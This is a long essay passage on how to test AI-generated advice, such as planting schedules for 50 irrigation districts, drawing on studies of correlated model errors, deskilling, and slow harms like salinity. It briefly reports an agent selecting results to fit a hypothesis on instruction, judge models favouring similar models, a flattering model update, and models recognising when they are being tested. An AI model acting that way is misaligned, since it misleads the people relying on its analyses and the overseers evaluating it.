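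Claude Code ran 53 analyses per attempt on average and Codex ran 18, compared with 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the overlap between two analyses as the number of choices they shared, divided by the number of choices made in either. The typical overlap was 0.45 between two analyses by human teams, 0.45 between two by Claude Code, and 0.70 between two by Codex. The two agents' analyses overlapped more with each other (0.55) than with the human teams' analyses (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

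Despite their varied methods, both agents found the same average effect, a 0.008 standard deviation reduction in support. This would be reassuring if their methods had different weaknesses, but the study can't establish that their errors are independent. Nobody knows the true effect, so both agents may be right or both may be wrong in the same way. Both also seldom used the widest available set of countries, and both departed from the human estimates in the same direction on an overall index of support for social policy.

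Some evidence suggests that the agents do behave differently. When prompted to believe that immigration harms support for social policy, the two agents changed their methods in unrelated ways, and their estimates barely moved. When instructed to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code went from supporting it in 2 of 20 attempts to 18, while Codex went from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, so most of the new disagreement between the agents came from how they followed the instruction.

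Using different methods would protect the districts only against errors in method. If the harvest records contain no data on salt, 20 different ways of analysing them will all miss it.

### What would make the models more independent?

Buying from different companies helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection. A different architecture may not be enough either. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, and doubted they would add much diversity.

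Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble each other because they learn from the same data or from text written by other models, though they did not establish the cause. If they are right, the districts should look for models with different sources of information. One model could be trained on the valley's records of rainfall, yields and salt, and a specialised crop model could calculate how water and salt move through the soil. The models could also be trained for different aims, one for the highest average harvest and another for avoiding the worst harvests. These differences might make the models' errors less alike, but the districts would have to test this. They could run each model on past harvests and measure the correlation between the errors, although they could not do this for planting dates that no farmer has tried.

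A model with unusual information may also be less accurate, for instance because it was trained on data from one valley. Suppose the best general model misses the ideal sowing date by 10 days and the local model misses it by 15. If their errors are independent, a simple average of the two misses by 9 days, and an average that gives more weight to the better model misses by 8.3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the simple average misses by 11.2 days, which is worse than the general model alone, and even the best weighting is almost no improvement. A weaker model is therefore worth consulting only if its errors are fairly independent of the better model's.

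Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a job market with real résumés. Firms hired the worst staff when all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the best when they used the latest models from five companies. These models were more alike than a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Averaging, warnings and assignment

The districts could use several models by averaging their advice, by treating disagreement as a warning, or by assigning different models to different districts.

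Averaging works best for single numbers, such as a yield forecast, and can go badly wrong with whole schedules. If one model recommends sowing early and flooding the fields once, and another recommends sowing late and watering little and often, the average is a schedule that neither model recommended. Averaging also does not remove errors that the models share.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the strongest case for combining models. They accept that several different algorithms provide more information than a single one that is no better than any of them. But they argue that one algorithm combining them all can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better, though they doubt whether building it is practical. This is a good argument for combining the information the models already provide. But if the combined algorithm gives every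 district the same schedule, the districts get no new evidence about whether that schedule is good.

Treating disagreement between models as a warning takes little effort and can help the districts decide which advice to test first, but it misses mistakes the models share. Suppose two models each classify schedules as safe or unsafe for the soil, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the second model gives a different answer in 90 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, that falls to 36 per cent. When the two models agree, they are then wrong 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent if their errors were independent.

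Asking one model to check another's work has the same weakness. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One of them, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had got 51 per cent right and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

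Districts will try different schedules, and so give selection something to act on, only if the organisers assign them different models. The organisers could draw lots so that each of the five models advises ten districts, publish the harvests, and let districts copy the better schedules later. Without a lottery, most districts would probably choose the model with the best reputation, as both firms do in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical model.

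To see what assignment adds, suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of recommending a schedule that slowly brings salt up into the fields. To represent a correlation of 0.6, suppose also that there is a 60 per cent chance that all five models are right or wrong together. Otherwise, each is right or wrong independently of the others.

| Who advises the 50 districts | All districts get the harmful schedule | Some get it and others don't | Average number of districts affected |
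| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 10% | 0% | 5 |
| Five models, ρ = 0.6 | 6% | 16% | 5 |
| Five independent models | 0.001% | 41% | 5 |

Using more models makes it less likely that all the districts suffer together, and more likely that there are healthy fields near the salty ones, so people can compare them and work out what went wrong. Both advantages are much smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Using more models doesn't reduce the average number of districts affected.

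Assigning different models to different districts takes a long time to reveal modest differences. With the same random variation in harvests as before, comparing two groups of ten districts would take about 20 seasons to detect a difference of 3 units between their schedules, but only about three seasons to detect a difference of 8. In the meantime, the farmers assigned the weakest model would have smaller harvests.

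The trials don't require several models. Hedden and Raghavan note that firms often experiment with the algorithms they use, and the districts could likewise ask one model for five different schedules and assign those by lottery. This would produce real trials without giving some farmers a weaker model's schedule, but all five schedules would share the gaps in that model's information about the valley.

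Even with five models, there is a 6 per cent chance in this example that every schedule is harmful. Salt would then build up in all 50 districts, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal it. Detecting the harm would require a comparison with fields where farmers follow none of the models.

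## What does it take to keep alternatives without AI?

A field that farmers run without any model's advice is a retained alternative. It can expose a mistake that all the models share, and the districts can also compare it with the AI's schedule every season. They can go back to farming that way if the advice turns out badly or the system stops working. The field's farmers may also come up with variants that no model has suggested.

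Keeping old schedules for comparison takes the fewest districts. Suppose the AI's schedule reduces each harvest by 8 units. If ten of the 50 districts keep their old schedules, the loss will exceed twice the standard error after two seasons. With five such districts it takes four seasons, and with two it takes eight.

Going back is more demanding, because farmers need teachers as well as seed. If each district that still uses the old methods can train one other district a year, ten districts can restore them to all 50 in three years, but two districts would need five. Developing new variants requires farmers who keep adjusting the old schedules to new seed and weather. A schedule that nobody may change would also make the comparison with AI unfair, because it would fall behind for reasons unrelated to the AI.

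### Why a written record is not enough

Keeping alternatives without AI requires some farmers to go on using the old schedules, although it would be cheaper to write the schedules down, store some seed and let everybody follow the AI. A manual can't show what the old schedules would have yielded in this year's weather, and it leaves out anything its writers did without realising it. Following it also takes judgement, which people may lose without practice.

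According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a survey of AI's progress and its effects on human judgement, the best-established evidence of how automation affects people's skills comes from aviation. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills, but they get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If farming is similar, a farmer who has followed an AI's advice for ten years can still open a sluice, but he may no longer know when to open it in a dry year.

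Experiments have found that people can perform worse on their own after only minutes of using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 667 people a series of fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant for 11 of the problems, and it would give them the answer if they asked. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for people who had never had it. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but it had excluded more weak participants from the group without AI.

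Most of the harm seemed to fall on people who had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have done worse because they lost patience rather than because they lost skill.

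Good results with AI can hide a loss of skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who had requested help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed, and that their earlier scores with AI overstated what they could do alone. Similarly, the districts could not tell from ten good harvests under the AI's schedule whether their farmers could manage without it.

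These experiments used short sessions and unfamiliar tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a drop in performance right after using AI doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. To find out whether the drop lasts, researchers have to follow people who use AI at work.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The most discussed study of this kind comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

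The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Something other than AI could still have caused the drop, because no group of doctors went without the tool throughout. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier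 or more tired doctors may have found fewer growths. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not adjust for workload. They later described the study as "hypothesis-generating".

If the drop is real, it also affects how to compare results with and without AI. In the months after the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent without. A trial that started then would have shown a gain of about 3 percentage points from AI, even though both figures were below the earlier 28.4 per cent. A comparison in the districts could mislead in the same way if farmers use the AI on some fields and the old schedule on others. The comparison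 districts therefore need farmers who don't use the AI at all.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

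| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be an effect of alternating between working with and without AI, which fades once the AI is gone. If so, people could go back to an older method without a lasting loss of skill.

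But the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The AI had not helped this group, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

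AI can also teach people skills they can use without it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who had practised stitching with an AI guide kept their advantage in sessions without it. The guide showed them how experts move, so they could repeat the movements alone. An opaque planting schedule, by contrast, gives farmers dates but doesn't teach them how to work out next year's.

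### How many people does it take to keep a skill alive?

Even people who practise regularly grow old, and others have to learn from them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model to explain why a population might lose skills this way. Zhong and colleagues took their learning equation from it, including the typical error α and the spread β. Skill is kept or improved only if the luckiest of N learners does at least as well as the person they all copied. This requires

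N > exp(α/β − 0.577)

A skill that is hard to copy has a high α/β, and each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7.

| α/β | People needed |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 84 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Suppose running the old schedules has an α/β of 7, and 40 people in each district know how to do it. All 50 districts together have 2,000 such people, so the skill is safe. Ten exempt districts have only 400, so the skill slowly declines. Sixteen districts, with 640 people, would be just enough to maintain it.

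However, all 640 farmers must be able to learn from the same best farmer. Sixteen districts with no contact between them would be 16 separate groups of 40, and each would lose the skill much faster. So the districts that keep the old methods should stay in close touch with one another, even if they keep their distance from the AI's users.

A good manual would also reduce learners' errors, so the districts would need fewer practitioners, though they would still need some. If the manual lowered α/β from 7 to 5, then 84 people would be enough, and three districts could supply them.

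These numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured α/β for irrigation. Henrich assumes that one number describes a person's skill and that everybody recognises and copies the most skilled person. Farmers would find it difficult to recognise that person when luck moves their harvests by 15 units, and if they copy someone less skilled, they need more people to keep the skill.

Henrich uses Tasmania as his historical case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools on the island from 18,000 years ago, but none from the last 3,500 years. Cold-weather clothing seems to have disappeared too. Henrich argues that the islanders had become too few to keep their more complex skills, while simple ones survived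 or improved.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no archaeological evidence that population size directly affects how fast a society innovates, and they argue that the Tasmanian record contradicts the model's predictions. Defenders of the model reply that Vaesen and colleagues ignored other studies linking population size to innovation. The dispute leaves the threshold without solid historical support. The more modest idea that a complex skill is at risk when very few people practise it doesn't depend on Tasmania, but it doesn't specify a number of districts.

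### Bali's water temples

In *Priests and Programmers* (1991), the anthropologist Stephen Lansing describes how outside experts in Bali replaced an irrigation schedule that had worked for centuries. Balinese rice farmers belong to local irrigation associations called subaks, and subaks along the same river traditionally agreed on their planting dates at water temples.

Planting dates have to balance sharing water with controlling pests. If all the subaks plant at once, they all need water in the same weeks. If each plants when it likes, rats and insects can always move to rice growing nearby. When neighbouring subaks harvest together and leave their fields without rice for a while, the pests starve. Through the temples, the subaks could coordinate planting within each group of neighbours and stagger it between groups.

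In the 1970s, the Indonesian government promoted new high-yielding rice and urged farmers to plant as often as they could, without waiting for the temples' schedule. Harvests rose at first, but then officials began to report confusion over water and outbreaks of pests. Many farmers went back to coordinated planting in the 1980s, and the Asian Development Bank, which had paid for an irrigation project on the island, later conceded that ignoring the traditional system had been costly.

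Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer tested the explanation in 1993 with a simulation of 172 subaks along two rivers. Each simulated subak started with a random planting pattern and then copied whichever neighbour had the best harvest. Within roughly a decade, groups of subaks with matching dates had formed, much like the real temple groups, and harvests had risen. So copying successful neighbours could have produced the system without anyone designing it, although the simulation can't show that it did.

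Other parts of the story are in dispute. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich objected in 1999 that the simulation leaves out politics and colonial history. Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin argued in 2003 that Bali's kings had more control over irrigation than Lansing allowed. The pest outbreaks may also have had another cause, since insecticides had killed the natural enemies of the brown planthopper, a rice pest. The planthopper also caused great damage on Java, where there were no water temples to bypass. Indonesia banned 57 insecticides for use on rice in 1986, at about the time Balinese farmers were returning to the old schedules, and either change could have helped them.

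But whatever caused the pests, the farmers were able to go back to the old schedules. The subaks still existed, the temples still held their festivals, and only about a decade had passed, so most of the people who had used those schedules were still farming. After 40 years, the festivals might have continued with no one left who could set the dates.

### Two kinds of weather forecast

Weather forecasters keep an older method running because they still need it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI system alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. The physics-based model calculates how air, heat and moisture will move, while the AI system has learned from decades of past weather. At launch, ECMWF reported that the AI system did better than the physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20 per cent.

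ECMWF can compare the two every day, because the weather soon shows which forecast was closer. It also has a strong reason to keep the physics-based model, since the AI system starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that the physics-based system produces. But sharing this estimate makes the physics-based model a less independent check, because an error in the estimate affects both forecasts. The AI system would also lose its starting point if the physics-based system stopped working, so neither is a complete fallback for the other.

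In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's older, physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than several leading AI models. The AI models had learned from past weather, which did not include such extremes. The US weather agency NOAA introduced its own AI models in December 2025 and reported that combining their forecasts with physics-based ones gave better results than either kind alone.

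The districts can't easily copy this arrangement. Forecasters produce several forecasts a day, while the districts get one harvest a year. Forecasters can also run two systems without anyone having to use the worse forecast, but a district that keeps the old schedule may lose part of its income.

### Ways to keep an alternative in use

The districts could share that burden by taking turns. If ten districts at a time are exempt from the AI's schedule for five seasons, each district is exempt for five seasons in every 25. Rotation is fair, and over time it would give farmers in every district some experience with the old methods. But each district would wait 20 years between turns, and even two-season turns would leave gaps of eight years. Rotation is also a poor way to detect slow harms, because if the AI's schedule brings salt up into the fields over ten years, a district that returns to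 the old schedule in year 11 will already have salty fields.

At least a few districts should therefore keep the old schedules permanently. Five would be enough to detect a loss of 8 units in four seasons. The other districts can compensate them if they harvest less. The rest of the exemptions can rotate.

People in districts that follow the AI can still practise working without it. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors can safely hand some tasks to AI if hospitals preserve the skills needed when it fails or misleads. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Nobody has established how often people need such practice.

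Farmers could also write down their own planting dates each spring before they see the AI's. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people were told to adopt an AI's output. Working without the AI 20 minutes later, they reasoned worse than people who had never used it. People who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not show this decline. Writing down dates would take little effort and would keep farmers thinking about the decision. But no one would plant by those dates, so the habit would not show whether they were any good.

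Paid specialists could keep the seed, maintain a few old ditches and teach. This is cheaper than exempting whole districts, but by Henrich's formula a staff of 20 can sustain a skill only if its α/β is below about 3.6. Specialists are therefore better suited to skills that a manual covers well. They also work on only a few plots, so they may never face a dispute between two villages over water in a dry summer.

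Any of these measures can become a formality. The exempt districts might quietly ask an AI on their phones. A practice day might use last year's weather, for which everyone already knows the right dates. The specialists might end up flooding a single field as a display for visitors. The alternative would still exist on paper, but it would no longer provide a fair comparison, a usable fallback or new ideas.

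People can also lose confidence in their own judgment. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of hospital staff who plan radiation treatment with AI, quotes a physicist who would "sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." A physicist like this may still have the skill but hesitate to use it when the AI is wrong.

The organisers can check for this by watching how farmers set planting dates. In a district that really uses the old methods, the dates change from year to year with the weather, farmers argue about them, and young people learn to set them. Every few years, the organisers could also choose two or three districts by lottery to spend a season without the AI. If their harvests fall far below those of the districts that never stopped using the old methods, the fallback has already weakened, and the organisers can start retraining farmers while the AI still works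 everywhere else.

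## Which errors would still get through?

Some bad recommendations will pass even if the organisers choose trial sites by lot so that they aren't unusually favourable, consult several models while allowing for their shared mistakes, and keep some farmers working without any of the models. A trial can still miss a harm that is very rare, appears late, also reaches the comparison group or affects something nobody measures.

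### Disasters that haven't happened yet

Imagine that all 50 districts follow the new schedule for five years and none has a disaster, such as the loss of a whole crop. That makes 250 district-years without one. If each district has a probability p of disaster every year, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n district-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

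p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 district-years, the bound is about 1.2 per cent a year. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples above 30, the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of cases. At 1.2 per cent a year, the 50 districts would have six disasters a decade, and five years without one can't rule that out. If only 25 districts had followed the schedule, the bound would be 2.4 per cent a year, or 12 disasters a decade once all 50 adopted it.

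The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that using the rule to assign frequencies can make unseen side effects look more common than they are. If people assumed the upper limit for every disaster they could imagine, they would never adopt anything.

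The calculation also assumes that districts fail independently. If one cause would strike them all together, such as a kind of drought that the schedule handles badly, 50 districts in the same year count as only one observation. Five years without a failure are then five observations, and the bound rises to about 45 per cent a year. Bringing it down to 5 per cent would take 59 years without a shared disaster, however many districts took part. A tradition that has gone a century without one has a bound of about 3 per cent, as long as conditions stay the same.

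American maize growers suffered losses from a shared cause in 1970. Most of that year's hybrid seed came from plants with a trait called Texas male sterility, which made seed production more efficient. A new race of a leaf blight fungus was extremely destructive to maize with this trait, and the country lost about 16 per cent of its crop, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that researchers discovered the new race in the Philippines in 1961, but that it first appeared in the Corn Belt, the main American maize region, in 1969. A field trial there before 1969 would have found nothing wrong with the trait, however many farms took part.

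*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* rejects the usual view that breeders and seed companies made a grievous error, and calls the epidemic an unlucky result of a useful advance. But bad luck could do this much damage only because so many farms planted maize with the same weakness. The plant pathologist Jerald Pataky says a solution was in place just two years later, after one cycle of seed production, and that average yields were then 10 per cent higher than ever before.

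Simulation is the best way to check for rare harms, because a computer can test a schedule against 1,000 years of invented weather. If no shared disaster occurred, the bound would fall to 0.3 per cent, but only for the kinds of disaster that the simulation includes. A simulation of the Corn Belt in 1965 could have predicted the epidemic only if someone had included the Philippine fungus.

### Harms that appear after the trial

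In the south-west of Western Australia, farmers replaced deep-rooted native plants with annual crops and pasture, whose shallow roots let more rain through to the groundwater, according to the state agriculture department's *The scale of the dryland salinity problem*. The groundwater then rises and brings up salt from deep in the soil, but so slowly that a five-year trial of clearing would probably have recorded good harvests and no salt.

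A Royal Commission in the state dismissed the threat in 1917 and promoted more clearing, according to The Conversation's *Even far from the ocean, Australia’s drylands are riddled with salty groundwater* (2024). In 1924 a railway engineer, W. E. Wood, published the correct explanation. The Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development's *Dryland salinity* says landholders reported about 73,000 hectares of salt-affected farmland in 1955 and 933,000 in 2002, but cautions that only four of the surveys covered all farming areas and asked the same question. Some of the increase may therefore be due to better reporting. Satellite mapping, adjusted for errors, put the area at about 1.75 million hectares in 2018. The full extent may take decades to centuries to develop.

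One reply is to keep watching the first sites after the trial ends. This protects other districts only if the first sites are far enough ahead. In a rollout with five yearly waves, the last ten districts start four seasons after the first ten. If salt appears after ten harvests under the schedule, the last ten districts will already have had six when the first ten discover it. With three seasons between waves, the last ten would not have started.

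Medicines give some idea of how long monitoring must last. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of ten years between launch and first withdrawal for drugs introduced after 1960. For a quarter of them, it took 19 years or more. These figures cover only drugs harmful enough to be withdrawn, so they don't show how long a typical harm stays hidden. Many problems are found sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that of 52 new cancer drugs US regulators approved early between 2011 and 2020, 36 later received a safety action, usually a new warning. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. A few years of follow-up would therefore catch many harms, but not the slowest to appear.

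A partial explanation can shorten the wait because people then know what to measure. If the water table lies 6 metres down and rises by 30 centimetres a year, it will take about 13 years to come within 2 metres of the surface, a depth at which an Australian audit in 2000 counted land as at risk. But after three years, anyone can measure the 90-centimetre rise by lowering a tape into a well. The districts can do this without knowing why the AI chose its dates, as long as they know what extra water does underground, which a hydrologist can tell them.

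Early signs also produce false alarms. The same audit classed 3.55 million hectares as at risk, but the Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development says this overestimated the area affected, because not all land above a shallow water table turns salty. An explanation helps only if people act on it, and the salty area was still growing nearly a century after Wood published his.

### When the comparison group changes too

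If the new schedule takes water from downstream, it might raise the harvest by 4 units in each of 25 trial districts and lower it by 4 units in each of the other 25. The comparison would then show a gain of 8 units per district, although the total harvest had not changed. Spillovers can make a recommendation look better than it is, as in this case, or hide a benefit.

Cotton in China provides an example of each. Bt cotton carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain insects, including the pink bollworm. *The Halo Effect* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2012) used 16 years of counts from six provinces, where Bt cotton's share of the crop grew from zero to 94 per cent. By 2010, ordinary cotton had 91 per cent fewer bollworm eggs and 95 per cent fewer larvae than before Bt cotton arrived. Female moths don't distinguish between the two kinds of cotton, so moths from ordinary fields lay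 some of their eggs on Bt plants, where most of the larvae die. A farmer who compared the two kinds of field in 2010 would have found few bollworms in either, and might have concluded that Bt cotton made little difference.

A small trial would have missed this benefit as well. The bollworm population shrank much faster once Bt cotton made up more than about 65 per cent of the crop. The threshold is uncertain because the share jumped from 62 to 84 per cent in one year. There was also no comparison region without Bt cotton, although temperature and rainfall did not explain the decline. Entomologists had predicted the effect from the moths' behaviour, so a partial explanation could have led trial organisers to look beyond the treated fields.

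Bt cotton also harmed growers of other crops. *Mirid bug outbreaks in multiple crops* reports on ten years of field trials in northern China. Farmers sprayed Bt cotton less, so mirid bugs, which the Bt protein doesn't control, multiplied in the cotton and became pests in several other crops. If a trial had compared Bt cotton with those crops, their losses would have made Bt cotton look more profitable than it was.

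Price changes can spread a policy's effects across a whole country. In *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions*, Bergquist, Faber and colleagues (2022) used a model of Uganda's economy, with about 4.5 million households, to simulate a 75 per cent subsidy for fertiliser and improved seed. When only a small sample of households in one parish received the subsidy, their real incomes rose by 4.4 per cent on average. When all rural households received it, the same sample gained 3.6 per cent, because larger harvests lowered the prices of some crops, while farm wages rose. The gain fell from 8 to 6 per cent for farmers with a lot of land, but rose from 2.5 to 4 per cent for those with little land, who earn more of their income from wages.

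Organisers can look for spillovers by varying the share of people who receive the advice in different areas. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (2020) describes such a trial in Pakistan, where an organisation sends farmers advice by phone. The researchers grouped the farmers by tehsil, a large administrative area. In the first wave, about 50 per cent of farmers received weather forecasts, with a slightly higher share in some tehsils than in others. In the second wave, about 70 per cent received them. This design can reveal effects between villages in the same tehsil, but it assumes that tehsils hardly affect one another.

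The Ugandan model suggests that prices can break this assumption. When Bergquist and colleagues extended the subsidy to everyone in a single subcounty, the average gain did not change, and it fell only as the subsidy spread across the country. A trial can't easily vary the share of a whole country that receives a subsidy, so researchers have to simulate that effect. The simulation still depends on trials, because its results were sensitive to estimates of how strongly farmers respond to prices.

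Some recommendations can't be tried locally. An AI might advise a central bank on its interest rate, but a country with one currency can't set one rate for half its towns and another for the rest. The same problem arises with proposals to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics argue that the effect of a small test would be lost in normal climate variation, while a large test would amount to carrying out the policy. *Can we test geoengineering?* uses climate simulations to argue that a test below full strength could give meaningful results within a decade. Such a test would limit the strength of the policy rather than the number of places it affects. But scientists would have to judge the result against a model's prediction, because there is no second Earth to compare with.

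### Models that are gone before the results arrive

A planting trial may take eight years, and few AI models stay in use that long. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers get at least six months' notice before a generally available model is retired, and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. GPT-5 lasted about six months in ChatGPT, from its release in August 2025 to the retirement that OpenAI (2026) scheduled for 13 February 2026. An eight-year trial could span sixteen successive models with that lifespan.

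Evidence about a recommendation can remain useful after the model that made it is retired, if people can write the recommendation down. A list of planting dates, for example, stays the same without the model. If 25 districts have tested the list for eight seasons, their results still apply, at least in similar weather.

But if the AI chooses new dates every spring, the districts are testing how it chooses, and a new model may choose differently. They could turn the old model's choices into a written rule, such as sowing ten days after the first heavy rain, and test that instead. The rule would lose some detail and could not improve with newer models. Districts could also run a model that anyone can download, and keep the same version for as long as their computers can run it.

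Some evidence carries over from one model to the next. The organisers could give both models the conditions of 100 past springs and compare the dates they recommend. If the models agree in 90, the old results are still useful for conditions like those, and the districts can concentrate new trials on conditions like those in the other ten. But if those ten are the driest springs, the new model is untested in the conditions where mistakes do the most harm. A developer's record with earlier models is even weaker evidence, which can help the districts decide which new schedule to try first but can't replace the trial.

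### Copying the wrong kind of success

Districts copy schedules that appear to work, so a flaw in how they measure harvests can lead them to spread one that doesn't. Grain with 18 per cent moisture weighs about 5 per cent more than the same grain dried to 14 per cent. If the districts weigh their grain straight from the field, a schedule that makes them harvest earlier could appear to add 5 units when the extra weight is only water. That is more than the true gain of 3 units they hope to detect. A larger trial would make them more confident in the false result, and faster copying would spread the schedule sooner.

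A practice may also spread because it is easy to follow, as a list of dates is, or because people like it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then restored it partly because some paying users said they preferred it and needed more time to move their work. Those users may have known what suited them, but a flattering update to the same model earlier in 2025 had shown that people can also like bad advice.

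Tests of the models themselves can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use well above chance.

The districts can reduce these problems by choosing several measures before planting, including dry weight, groundwater depth and farm debt. They can let the people a schedule could harm choose some of the measures, and keep other measures secret from the developer so that nobody can train a model to score well on them. But every list will leave something out, and a schedule can improve every listed measure by making something unlisted worse.

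### Tighter limits on what cannot be undone

Simulation, follow-up and partial explanations work best for harms that somebody has thought of, but limits on irreversible steps can also protect against unforeseen ones. While the evidence is still coming in, the organisers could let districts change their planting dates but forbid them to fill in old ditches or drill deep wells. They could also limit the schedule to 30 districts. If a shared disaster then destroyed every harvest grown under it, the other 20 districts would still have food and seed.

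Such limits should depend on how hard a step is to reverse, not on how safe it has looked so far, because five years without problems are weak evidence that a shared disaster is unlikely. But people also have to recognise which steps are hard to reverse. Clearing land in Western Australia may have looked reversible, since farmers could replant trees, but replanting doesn't quickly remove the salt.

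American cotton growers have used a limit of this kind. If every field contains Bt cotton, the few insects that can survive the protein breed with one another, and resistance spreads. From 1996 to 2005, growers therefore planted refuges of ordinary cotton, mainly to delay resistance by keeping susceptible pink bollworms alive. Pests can do more damage to the ordinary cotton, but their regional decline may reduce that damage. Wan and colleagues suggest that the Yangtze valley could plant less than 94 per cent Bt cotton and still suppress the bollworm, while substantially slowing the evolution of resistance.

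## When are the forgone benefits worth it?

Cotton growers lose part of their crop to refuges, and every safeguard for the 50 districts also means giving up some benefit. If the AI's schedule is good, each district that waits for trial results misses the extra harvest. Whether the safeguards are worth that loss depends on how likely the schedule is to be bad, how much lasting damage a bad one would do, and how soon anyone would notice.

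### A break-even calculation

Suppose we can either try the schedule in five districts for two years or adopt it in all 50 now. A good schedule gains each district 1 unit a year, while a bad one loses each district 1 unit a year and does lasting damage worth R, for example by making the soil salty. Let p be the chance that the schedule is bad. Assume for now that the trial always correctly shows whether the schedule is good or bad, and that if all 50 districts adopted a bad schedule, they would also notice after two years and drop it.

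The five trial districts do the same thing under both plans, so only the other 45 matter. If the schedule is good, each of them forgoes 2 by waiting. If it is bad, each avoids a loss of 2 + R. Waiting is better when

p × (2 + R) > (1 − p) × 2, or p > 2/(4 + R)

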